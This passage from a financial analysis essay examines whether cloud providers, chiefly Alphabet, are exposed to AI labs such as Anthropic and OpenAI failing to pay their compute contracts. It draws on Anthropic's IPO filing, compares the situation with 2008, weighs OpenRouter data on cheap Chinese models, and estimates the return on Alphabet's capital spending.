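Suppose that in 2026 a lab signs the five-year contract from the earlier example, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion a year from 2028 to rent half of the imaginary data centre. The full $7.5 billion enters the owner's backlog immediately. Over the next two years, the owner spends $10 billion on the building and servers while the lab pays nothing. If the lab fails at the end of 2029, it will have paid $3 billion. The other $4.5 billion drops out of the backlog, and the owner has to find a new tenant for two-year-old chips.

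Once the servers are running, the owner has spent most of the money, but the lab has paid only for the time it has used. From then on, the owner bears the risk that the lab won't pay for the rest, however strict the contract.

Anthropic's contracts with the three biggest cloud companies are strict. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the terms, which Anthropic disclosed in November before its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on the stock market.

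| Supplier | Minimum payment, $ billion | Period | If Anthropic wants to pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 121.3 | April 2026 to July 2033 | It owes the difference if it uses less than the minimum |
| Amazon | 110.0 | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and it can cancel only if Amazon commits a serious breach and doesn't put it right |
| Microsoft | 44.9 | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

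Some of Anthropic's other contracts are less binding. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts $213.8 billion of this in arrangements that Anthropic has a right to end or that depend on conditions not yet met. According to inter.capital, Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, as SpaceX first disclosed it in May, let either side leave with 90 days' notice.

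A non-cancellable contract gives Google the right to be paid, but a lab that runs out of money can't honour it. The lab would probably ask for a lower price or more time first, and Google might well agree if it had thousands of machines and no other customer ready to use them. American law lets a bankrupt company reject contracts that it hasn't finished performing. Google would then keep its machines but have to claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors. Alphabet would still owe its own suppliers, and it has promised them far more than Google Cloud's customers have promised to pay it.

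### How much Google depends on the two labs

Jefferies analysts estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied about 45% of Google Cloud's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25% at Microsoft's Azure and 6% at Amazon's cloud. Google Cloud took in $24.8 billion that quarter, so the two labs' share would be roughly $11 billion.

The $11 billion figure is probably too high. The 45% is a share of Google Cloud Platform, which rents out computing, whereas the $24.8 billion also includes office software such as Gmail for companies. Anthropic's accounts also show that its compute bill from all suppliers was about $5.6 billion that quarter. Even if all of that went to Google, OpenAI would have had to pay Google about $5.4 billion to make up the rest, but OpenAI's largest known contracts are with other companies. Jefferies may have counted something more, such as what Google's customers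 pay to use Anthropic's models through Google Cloud.

American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that brings in 10% or more of its total revenue. Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter, so a customer would have to pay it nearly $12.8 billion a quarter to reach that threshold. Because the total includes search advertising, a customer could dominate Google Cloud's revenue and still fall below the threshold, in which case Alphabet wouldn't have to disclose it.

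The $121.3 billion minimum in Anthropic's filing equals about a fifth of Google Cloud's $561 billion backlog. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU computing between 2028 and 2031, but leaves this out of its table of obligations. If Google already counts that spending, Anthropic's share of the backlog is between 40% and 50%. The hosting contract dates from March 2026, so it probably accounts for part of the $222 billion jump in the backlog that quarter.

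Wood's estimate that the labs owe half of the four companies' backlog also looks a little high. By early 2026 OpenAI had contracts, announced or reported in the press, worth about $250 billion with Microsoft, $300 billion with Oracle and $138 billion with Amazon. Those contracts and Anthropic's $276 billion of minimum payments add up to about 41% of the $2.34 trillion backlog, though the companies may have other deals they haven't published.

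### Whether Anthropic can pay

The best evidence about either lab's finances is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, which it filed on 26 October and amended a week later. Wood describes the labs as tenants that are still burning cash. This was true of Anthropic in 2025, when it made an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). But recently its customers, rather than its investors, have been paying its compute bills. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that it had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion.

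Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the company attributed the loss to two expenses. It spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and took a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the charity charge, it would have made a profit. The short-term contracts are also good evidence for the shortage Porat describes, because a large customer paid extra to get machines quickly.

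In her October essay about Porat and Wood, Shontell cited a newsletter's suggestion that Anthropic's growth "may have flattened". *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. Still, a company that kept growing 47% a quarter would more than quadruple in size in a year.

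Quarterly totals can't entirely rule out that sales flattened. If monthly sales had climbed steeply until June and then levelled off, the third-quarter total would still have been much higher than the second. Anthropic left October's sales rate blank in the amended filing. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown on unpopular models, strong competition from OpenAI and possibly the summer, and expects growth to pick up again. Nolan also notes that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, a small effect so far but the one Wood would look for.

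Anthropic's future bills are much larger than its present ones. It expects to pay $69.8 billion in the twelve months from September 2026, and to have paid nearly half of the $895.4 billion by the end of 2030. That means paying roughly $115 billion a year after the first year. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of every dollar of revenue on compute. At that ratio, it would need about $200 billion of yearly revenue to cover the later payments, three times its third-quarter rate.

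Anthropic's own customers have promised very little of the money it has committed to spend on compute. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from companies that pay by usage, and that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted revenue in June, which would cover its compute commitments for less than two months. Google's backlog from Anthropic is under a firm contract, but Anthropic's ability to pay depends on thousands of much looser contracts with its own customers.

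Anthropic does have large cash reserves. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received $91.6 billion from the IPO and $26.0 billion from a private sale of shares to business partners. Added to the $131.9 billion it held in September, that makes about $250 billion before fees.

If Anthropic's growth stopped completely, its cash would run out around the end of 2030, by a rough calculation. At the third-quarter rate, it takes in $68 billion a year and spends about $23 billion on things other than compute, leaving $45 billion for compute. It would be $25 billion short in the first year and $70 billion short each year after that. (If it also had to pay for the additional TPU computing, the cash would run out about a year sooner.) If revenue fell by half, the cash would run out in the middle of 2029. The calculation ignores interest and assumes that Anthropic doesn't raise more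 money, or renegotiate or cancel any commitments.

Anthropic is unlikely to default in the next two years, even if its business disappoints. But Google's contract runs until 2033, and many of the data centres Alphabet is starting to build now will open around when Anthropic would run short of money if its business stagnated.

### What is known about OpenAI

OpenAI hasn't sold shares to the public or published accounts like Anthropic's, so any judgement about it is much less certain. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and would end that year with sales running at more than $20 billion a year. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The $1.4 trillion and $600 billion figures may not cover the same things, but they suggest that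 a lab's announced plans don't reliably predict what a cloud company will receive.

OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in a funding round that closed in March 2026, according to youraireference.pages.dev (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of $1.25 trillion, a target it had already lowered. Selling a tenth of its shares at that valuation would raise $125 billion, about the average annual spending under the $600 billion plan.

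Investors are still willing to fund the labs. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that Anthropic sold its shares above the range it had first proposed, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The sale came two weeks after a severe fall in technology shares. Wood's credit crisis may still come, but Anthropic's IPO isn't an early sign of it.

### How the money goes round

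Google is both a supplier to Anthropic and one of its shareholders, and so are Amazon and Microsoft. Critics call the arrangement circular. In Google's case it works like this:

1. Google buys shares in Anthropic for cash.
2. Anthropic rents computing from Google Cloud, whose revenue and backlog rise.
3. With more computing, Anthropic develops better models, sells more, and raises money from other investors at a higher price per share.
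4. Google revalues its own shares at the new price and counts the increase as profit, although it hasn't sold any.
5. The higher revenue and profit help Google to justify more data centres and another investment in Anthropic.

Suppose Google pays $10 billion for a tenth of a lab, and the lab spends the $10 billion on Google's cloud. Google gets its cash back, less the cost of running the machines, and keeps the shares. In effect it has exchanged computing for shares, and investors can't infer from the $10 billion of cloud revenue whether anyone outside the two companies wants AI. If another investor then buys shares at three times the price Google paid, Google also reports a $20 billion gain.

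Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Amazon then wrote up the value of its Anthropic shares by about $50.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to its quarterly report, quoted in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the seven partners that bought the $26.0 billion of shares in November.

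But Anthropic's current demand for compute doesn't depend on its suppliers' money. Its revenue exceeded its compute bill by $6 billion in the second quarter and $7 billion in the third, and it still has most of the money it has raised. The circular arrangement will matter more when the bills rise, or if customers leave.

Anthropic could also lose some of Google's funding if its sales disappoint, just when it has most trouble paying Google Cloud. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), which examines the exhibits to the prospectus, reports that Google can make $30 billion of the funding depend on Anthropic reaching revenue targets. The chip designer Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for equipment, so it can record Anthropic as a customer before Anthropic has paid it anything. The debt normally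 carries 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to what it owes instead of paying in cash, so the amount would double in about eight years.

### Paper profits and paper losses

Wood thinks these share revaluations have distorted the hyperscalers' profits. He calculates that the annual profit of four hyperscalers rose by $222 billion, to $581 billion, in the year to June 2026. Over the same period their non-operating gains, mostly increases in the value of stakes in private companies, rose by $224 billion, enough to account for the entire increase in profit.

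The comparison is a fair warning about headline profits, but it doesn't show that the companies' businesses have stopped growing. If Wood's profit figure is after tax and the gains are before tax, as is usual, they aren't directly comparable. At a 21% tax rate, $224 billion of gains adds about $177 billion to profit, or 80% of the increase. Alphabet's operating income, which excludes gains on shares, rose 30% from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2026.

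That quarter also showed how quickly such gains can reverse. Gerut reports that Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its equity investments. Its earnings fell from $2.87 to $2.12 a share even though its operating income rose. The analyst Luke Lango attributed the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX and dismissed it as "accounting noise". He was right that the loss cost Alphabet no cash and did not affect its data centres. The same is true of the gains, so investors should ignore them too when they judge whether capex is earning a return.

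Anthropic's accounts show the same effect in reverse. It reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026, almost entirely because it had issued notes that convert into shares, and the amount it owed the noteholders grew as the shares became more valuable. Anthropic's rising value therefore increased both its suppliers' reported profits and its own reported loss, but neither figure is a good measure of its ability to pay for compute.

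Hyperscalers' profits are likely to swing more from now on. While Anthropic was private, shareholders generally revalued their stakes only after a new transaction, and those transactions took place at rising prices. Since 19 November its shares have traded every day. A company that owns 10% of Anthropic would have a paper loss of $15 billion if the shares fell 10% from the IPO valuation, which is more than a third of Alphabet's quarterly operating income.

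### Is it like 2008?

Wood compares a hyperscaler that builds for a lab to a lender that gave a mortgage to someone with a doubtful income. Both rely on somebody to keep paying for years, and both can suffer many losses at the same time. When house prices fell across the country, many households defaulted at once, although mortgage lenders thought they had spread their risk over thousands of them. A collapse in the price of tokens would likewise hurt OpenAI and Anthropic together.

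The financing has started to resemble mortgage securities before 2008, in that outsiders can't easily see who would lose money if a large tenant failed. augment.market's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported deal of about $36 billion that keeps the debt for chips Anthropic leases off Anthropic's balance sheet. Shontell cites estimates that private lenders have more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, often to neoclouds or to companies that exist only to own particular assets.

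The comparison is weaker on the source of the payments. The homeowners in the comparison could pay only by refinancing, whereas Anthropic received $33 billion from its customers in the first nine months of 2026. Those customers bought something they could use at once, and they could have stopped buying it. Anthropic isn't relying on new investors to pay this year's rent, although this doesn't guarantee that its customers will pay three times as much in 2029.

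A cloud company owns the machines it rents out. If a lab defaults, Google can rent them to someone else or use them for Search, whereas a mortgage lender had to repossess and sell the house. But an AI chip, unlike a house, can't recover its value over ten years, so Google would have to find new customers quickly.

The greatest difference is who would absorb the loss. The investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of shareholders' money before it failed, so a 3% or 4% fall in the value of its assets was enough to ruin it. If Jefferies is right about the $11 billion, and Alphabet had lost all of it in the second quarter without saving anything on costs, its operating income would have fallen from $40.8 billion to about $30 billion. Alphabet's shareholders would have lost a lot of money, and the company might have had to write off some data centres, but it would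 have remained very profitable.

If a neocloud borrowed $8 billion at 9% to build the imaginary data centre, it would owe $0.72 billion of interest a year. If it then lost its $1.5 billion tenant, it would have $1.5 billion of revenue left and $0.8 billion of running costs. The remaining $0.7 billion wouldn't cover the interest. If Alphabet owned the same building and lost the same tenant, it would still have $0.7 billion a year after running costs while it looked for another.

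## Are cheap Chinese models taking the revenue?

Anthropic can pay Google in 2029 only if its customers are still paying it, and Wood expects many of them to switch to cheaper Chinese models. 龙 lists the figures behind that expectation. In the week to 27 September 2026, leading Chinese models handled 76.12 trillion tokens, compared with 14.2 trillion for leading American models, on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI models. The average price of a token had fallen 52% since May. By one estimate, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 performed 95% as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

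None of these figures measures revenue. Chinese models process most of the tokens on OpenRouter, but customers still spend more on American models for the most valuable work there. Alphabet also rents out the machines that produce tokens, so its position depends on where the cheap models run and how much it earns from each machine.

### What OpenRouter counts

OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through a single API, so they can switch models by changing a line of code. It publishes the number of tokens each model handles every week, and journalists add up the counts for the most-used models by country. The table combines Wood's figures with counts from four articles: Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), Chu's *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (2026), and 刘's *DeepSeek刷新纪录！中国大模型周调用量是海外模型9倍* (2026)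 and *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026).

| Week to | All models, trillion tokens | Leading Chinese models | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | 127 | 61.2 | 21.8 |
| 27 September | not given | 76.1 | 14.2 |
| 11 October | 172 | 86.7 | 19.0 |
| 29 November | 252 | 165.9 | 18.3 |
| 6 December | 235 | 135.4 | 21.3 |

The Chinese lead reached nine to one in late November and then narrowed to about six to one. Both ratios exaggerate the lead because they cover only the ten most-used models. In the week to 29 November, those ten handled 184 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens. If American models had handled all the rest, the Chinese lead would have been 166 trillion to 86 trillion, or less than two to one. For the same week, *中国AI大模型周调用量环比增近50%* (宋, 2026) gives a higher ratio, 11.9, because it counts only nine models and leaves out the tenth, which was American.

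American models have lost share on OpenRouter, but their volume has not fallen. ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models* reports two findings from the consultancy Juniper Research. American models handled 2.94 trillion tokens on the platform in February, against 4.12 trillion for Chinese ones, and the leading American labs' share of the platform's work had fallen from 70% to 30% in a year. The leading American models now handle at least six times the American total for February.

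OpenRouter's figures leave out most of the market. 刘 points out that they exclude traffic through the labs' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' private servers and consumer apps. They don't count a bank's use of Gemini under its Google Cloud contract, or a student's use of ChatGPT. Google's own API handles about 320 trillion tokens a week, more than all of OpenRouter. OpenRouter's figures can also understate Chinese gains, since they exclude companies that download a Chinese model and run it privately.

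OpenRouter's users chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably care more about price than typical corporate customers do. The data are useful for spotting changes in developers' preferences early, but they are weak evidence of who has won the market.

### Tokens and money

OpenRouter also publishes a breakdown of spending. In November, writing code accounted for 16.2% of all spending, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. Of that money, 22% went to Claude Opus 5.5, 10.1% to Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 6.4% to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The most-used model on the platform, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, took in 5.2%.

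That DeepSeek model handled about nine times as many tokens as Opus that week. If both models had the same mix of tasks, Opus earned about 40 times as much per token.

DeepSeek's token volume is worth little money. In the last full week of November, the same model handled 100 trillion tokens, a record for the platform. At $0.20 per million, the price Jefferies gave for V4.1 Flash in September, those tokens would cost $20 million, compared with the about $1.3 billion a week that Anthropic took in during the third quarter.

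Figures from outside OpenRouter also show a wide gap in revenue. MiniMax, another leading Chinese lab, had annualized revenue above $800 million in August, according to Wallstreetcn. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter alone was about $17 billion. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, and its estimate predates most of the Chinese gains, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the current market.

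In Axios's *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, an unnamed investor said that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries and leave 5% to OpenAI or Anthropic. The American labs could still take most of the revenue. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheap models can cost up to 50 times less. If the 5% cost 50 times as much per query as the rest, it would bring in 72% of the revenue.

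The American labs could still lose a lot of money without losing customers. They may have to cut prices to keep those customers, as OpenAI has, or lose new work to cheaper models. Pipeline's *AI Economics are Rapidly Reshaping Where Developers Buy AI* reports that Juniper describes two markets, one competing on price and the other on quality, and warns that they are converging. As the cheap models improve, some work moves out of the expensive market.

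### How close Kimi K3 came

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about a month after Anthropic released Fable 5. Axios reported that K3 rivalled Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key tests. Ten weeks earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities.

Wood's 95% estimate is now out of date. By 30 November Moonshot's newer K3.1 Pro ranked 11th on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. It was 18 points behind Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2, and 刘 reports that no Chinese model was in the top ten. That gap is large, since Gemini 4 Carbon had led the index a month earlier with 59 points (黄, 2026, *谷歌重夺大模型第一，华尔街却不买账*).

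American labs therefore seem able to regain their lead by releasing better models, but they may have only a few months to charge a high price for each one. This short window helps Wood's argument more than the rankings suggest, because a lab has to recover the cost of training a model before a cheap competitor catches up.

Chinese labs may also be catching up partly by distilling American models, which means training their own models to imitate the American models' answers. Distillation costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, as Fortune (2026) reported. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had used advanced Nvidia systems in Thailand that American export rules bar Chinese companies from buying.

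If the accusation is right, American labs could slow their rivals by guarding access to their models. 李 reports that Edison Lee's team at Jefferies doubts anyone can block distillation completely. The team pointed to Sapiens AI in Singapore, which has raised only about $20 million but had one of the 14 models on a leading list in September. So cheap competition doesn't come only from Chinese labs.

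### What the price index measures

The price figure Wood cites comes from an index by Silicon Data, a firm that tracks the cost of computing. The index fell 52% from its May peak to a record low of $0.98 per million tokens. An average price can fall because sellers cut prices or because customers buy more of the cheaper products.

Suppose customers buy 100 million tokens from an American lab at $4 per million and 100 million from a Chinese lab at $0.20 per million. The average price is $2.10 per million. If they then buy 380 million tokens from the Chinese lab and still buy 100 million from the American lab, the average falls to $0.99. The index would drop by more than half even though neither lab cut its price and the American lab lost no revenue.

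Some sellers did cut prices. Lee's team found that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was 74% cheaper than the company's previous version. But it also found that the leading labs were charging more for their new generations of models, partly to show investors that they could.

Juniper estimates that Chinese models are typically 60% to 90% cheaper than those of Anthropic and OpenAI, though individual gaps can be wider. According to 宋, Tencent charges 0.5 yuan (roughly 7 US cents) per million input tokens and 2 yuan (roughly 28 cents) per million output tokens for its Hy4 flash model. Gemini 4 Carbon costs about 30 times as much, although the two models aren't close substitutes for difficult work.

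### Where the cheap models run

A customer who replaces Claude with Kimi still has to run it on someone's chips. Suppose a company pays Anthropic $100 for a batch of work. At its third-quarter ratio, Anthropic spends $58 of that on compute, assuming for simplicity that it all goes to Google. If the company moves the work to an open-weight model on Google Cloud that costs 80% less, Anthropic loses the $100 and Google receives $20 instead of $58.

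Google has kept the customer but lost almost two-thirds of the revenue from that work. However, the smaller model uses fewer machines, and Google can rent out the spare ones immediately if other customers are waiting. In that case, the shortage Porat described protects Alphabet, but not Anthropic. Anthropic also has to pay Google its contractual minimum even if it no longer needs all the machines, so Google would not lose the $58 at once.

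Google may receive nothing if a customer goes directly to a Chinese company. Moonshot told Shontell that 70% of its usage comes from outside China. Alibaba and Baidu in effect give their models away and sell the compute to run them, according to ITPro, so they compete with Google Cloud as well as Gemini.

Western companies have reasons not to send their data to Chinese servers. Airbnb's customer service agent uses 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. After questions from Congress, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that Chinese companies had no access to any data. A company can keep its data from them by running an open-weight model on its own machines or in an American cloud. Google Cloud welcomes such business, and its chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told Fortune (2025) that customers can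 choose between TPUs and Nvidia chips and use other companies' models alongside Gemini.

| Alphabet's business | Likely effect of cheap open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Gemini sold by the token | Loses customers or has to cut prices |
| Computing rented to Anthropic | Safe while Anthropic can pay, then at risk |
| Computing rented to other customers | Gains if they run the models on Google Cloud, loses if they run them elsewhere |
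| TPU systems sold to customers | Gains from companies that run the models on their own premises |
| Search and YouTube | Little direct loss, because they sell advertising rather than tokens |

Selling TPUs gives Alphabet some protection against companies moving from the cloud to their own servers, which would otherwise be one of the worst effects of open-weight models for Google Cloud. But many companies will buy Nvidia's chips instead.

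Alphabet doesn't publish its revenue from selling Gemini by the token. At Silicon Data's average price, the API's October traffic would be worth about $16 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's annualized third-quarter revenue. The estimate is very rough because Gemini's average price could be far above or below the market's. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average roughly $17 billion a year, so the two exposed businesses could be similar in size. A price war would hurt Gemini's sales immediately, but it would hurt Anthropic's payments only once Anthropic ran low on cash.

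### Revenue per chip-hour

A cheaper token doesn't necessarily mean a less profitable data centre. For an owner who sells tokens,

revenue per chip-hour = tokens produced per hour × price per token

The electricity bill and depreciation for a busy chip are about the same whichever model it runs, so this figure largely determines whether the chip makes money. The numbers in the table are invented.

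| Change | Tokens per chip-hour, million | Price per million | Revenue per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | $1.00 | $10 |
| Output doubles and price halves | 20 | $0.50 | $10 |
| Price halves but output doesn't change | 10 | $0.50 | $5 |
| Smaller model, a tenth of the price | 100 | $0.10 | $10 |
| Smaller model, a twenty-fifth of the price | 100 | $0.04 | $4 |

A small model produces more tokens per hour because the chip does less arithmetic for each one. Many new models use a design called mixture of experts, in which each token uses only some of the parameters. DeepSeek's V3 models have 671 billion parameters but use 37 billion per token. Hy4 flash uses 12 billion of its 224 billion, so it needs about a third as much arithmetic per token as V3.

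It is a close question whether efficiency gains offset falling prices in 2026. If the 78% fall in Gemini's serving cost in 2025 came entirely from higher output per chip, that output rose about 4.5-fold that year. At the same pace, it would have risen 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold in the four or five months after May, while the average token price fell to 48% of its peak. Revenue per chip-hour would then have fallen by 10% to 20%. The real fall was probably smaller, because the average price fell partly as customers moved to small models, which also produce more tokens per chip.

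DeepSeek's 74% price cut is harder to match. After such a cut, a chip's owner needs 3.8 times as much output from it to earn the same revenue. Lee's team reported that V4.1 Flash needs about a quarter less high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. If memory were the only limit, that would raise output by about a third. DeepSeek must have found other savings or accepted a lower margin.

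*China is using the steel playbook on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the entrepreneur and commentator Scott Galloway calls cheap Chinese AI "modern-day steel dumping". Dumping means selling abroad at an unfairly low price, often below cost, to drive out competitors. If Galloway is right, prices may rise once the sellers run out of money or have driven out their rivals. But TQI capital, an investors' blog, reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sets prices to recover the cost of hardware in ten months and thinks he could still lower prices. At that rate, a chip that lasts five years would earn back its cost six times.

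Liang's figure, if accurate, is bad for American labs and fairly good for chip owners, because it would mean that DeepSeek can sustain its prices and that an efficient company can make a lot of money from its machines at those prices. Alphabet designs its own chips and runs them on a huge scale, so it is better placed than most to do the same. But other companies could copy the methods and cut prices until the extra profit disappeared.

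When token prices fall, customers who rent chips from Google by the hour bear the loss first. But they won't keep paying $12 an hour for a chip whose tokens bring in $10, so rents eventually fall too.

### When cheaper tokens raise spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued in *The Coal Question* that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Each engine needed less coal for the same work, but cheaper power made engines worth using in many more places. Technology executives often cite this effect, known as the Jevons paradox, to argue that cheaper AI will increase demand for chips.

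The paradox holds only if customers respond strongly enough to price, a response economists measure by elasticity. If elasticity is constant at *e*, halving the price multiplies use by 2 to the power *e*. Suppose engineers double each chip's output and sellers halve the price of a token. With an elasticity of 1.5, use grows to 2.8 times its old level, so customers need 41% more chips and spend 41% more. With an elasticity of 0.5, use grows to only 1.4 times its old level, and both chips and spending fall by 29%. The threshold is an elasticity of 1, where use doubles and neither chips nor spending changes.

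A law firm that summarises 1,000 contracts a month won't receive more contracts when summaries get cheaper, so its demand is inelastic. A programmer's demand can be very elastic, because an AI agent can try ten solutions instead of one and test them overnight. Demand may become less elastic once people run out of time to check what the agents produce.

OpenRouter's volume rose 29-fold in the year to late November, from 7.18 trillion tokens a week to 210 trillion. The average price would have had to fall by about 97% for spending on the platform to stay flat. Silicon Data's index had fallen by about half from its peak, so spending on OpenRouter almost certainly grew a great deal, as the paradox predicts. Lower prices weren't the only cause. The models also improved, some customers moved to OpenRouter from elsewhere, and programming grew from 11% of the platform's tokens to more than half,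 according to Juniper.

Requests grew much more slowly than tokens. OpenRouter handled 8.16 billion text requests in the week to 6 December, compared with about 1.1 billion a year before, according to 刘. Tokens per request therefore rose about fivefold, from roughly 5,600 to 29,000. An agent working on a large program resends much of the same text at every step, and a provider can store that text and process it again with little computation. Token volumes therefore exaggerate the growth in demand for chips. The Chinese lead also disappears when measured by requests, of which four American companies handled 46.9% and four Chinese companies 43.9%.

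Wood relied on the paradox when he recommended memory makers in June. If every model used a quarter less memory for the same work, as V4.1 Flash does, use would have to rise by more than a third before memory makers sold more. OpenRouter's volume doubled in the eleven weeks to 29 November, so his optimism about memory looks reasonable. But that optimism assumes data centres will be busy, so his prediction about the hyperscalers can come true only if revenue per chip-hour falls, and the evidence for that is weak so far.

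### Porat's answer

Porat takes Chinese competition seriously. At Davos in January, she told Semafor that heads of state say they would like to work with the United States but will work with China if America is absent (Goswami, 2026, *China could fill AI power vacuum, Google's Porat warns*). In October, when Shontell asked about the threat from cheap Chinese models, Porat answered with her capacity-constraint argument and said that a good return depends on the value Alphabet adds for its partners. Lake reports that when asked what winning would look like, she spoke of responsible deployment rather than ranking who is best.

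Her point about value is, in effect, that customers will pay more for a product they can't easily replace. Pichai made the claim directly in July, saying that product differentiation was driving Google Cloud's growth. His example was Gemini Enterprise, which offers tools for building AI agents, connections to a company's existing systems, and controls over costs and access, none of which come with a downloaded model.

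That is a good reason to think Google Cloud can keep large corporate customers, but it doesn't show that Gemini can command a high price. Competitors can build similar tools around an open-weight model, and Google's customers can choose another company's model. In July, The Standard's *Google increases capex forecast again after cloud driven quarterly beat* described Google as trailing in coding tools after it delayed a new Gemini model. Carbon has since improved Google's position, but at an introductory price.

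That price is 60% below what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Opus model, so Google's discount is similar to those of some Chinese labs. Low costs may let Google win a price war among American companies. But taking customers from Anthropic would weaken one of Google's largest tenants.

Western companies are releasing open-weight models too. Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released one in July, and Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron series because it expects customisable models to increase its chip sales, according to Axios. Amazon has since released one called Ergo.

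Amazon can afford to give a model away because it sells the compute customers need to run it. Google has the same incentive and has released an open-weight series, Gemma, since 2024. If American open-weight models become good enough to replace the Chinese ones, China will gain less market share than Wood expects, but the labs that charge for their models will face the same pressure on prices.

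## What has Alphabet's spending earned so far?

Google Cloud's operating margin rose from 23.7% in the third quarter of 2025 to 36.2% a year later, though a price war among AI companies should eventually squeeze it. The table shows Cloud's results beside Alphabet's capex, using Alphabet's earnings calls, capex figures from Rijo and, for the latest quarter, Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

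| Quarter | Alphabet's capex, $ billion | Cloud revenue, $ billion | Cloud operating profit, $ billion | Cloud margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 24.0 | 15.2 | 3.6 | 23.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 27.9 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 30.1% |
| Q1 2026 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 32.9% |
| Q2 2026 | 44.9 | 24.8 | under 9.0 | under 36.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 51.4 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 36.2% |

The limits for the second quarter of 2026 follow from a comment by Melissa Otto of S&P Global. Gerut reports that Otto said investors had feared Cloud's margin peaked in that quarter, but that it then widened to 36.2%.

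Over the year, capex and Cloud revenue both roughly doubled, and Cloud's profit tripled. Cloud's quarterly revenue grew by $15.5 billion, of which $7.5 billion, or 48%, became operating profit. AI drove much of this growth. In the first quarter of 2026, the largest contributor was what the company calls AI solutions, mainly Gemini models and the tools built around them, according to Alphabet's call transcript. Pichai said on the same call that this business had grown 800% in a year.

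### A rough return

At the latest quarter's rate, Cloud earns about $30 billion a year more than it did a year ago. Alphabet spent $160 billion on capex over the last four quarters, so the extra earnings are a return of about 19%, or roughly 15% after tax at the US rate of 21%. Research Affiliates put the yearly cost of capital at 8%, so by this measure the spending returns nearly twice its cost of capital.

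The calculation is crude because Alphabet doesn't publish how much capital each of its businesses uses. Reasonable changes to the method can raise or lower the result.

| How to count the return | Extra yearly profit, $ billion | Capital, $ billion | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud's extra profit on four quarters of capex | 30.1 | 159.8 | 19% |
| Same profit, half the capex | 30.1 | 79.9 | 38% |
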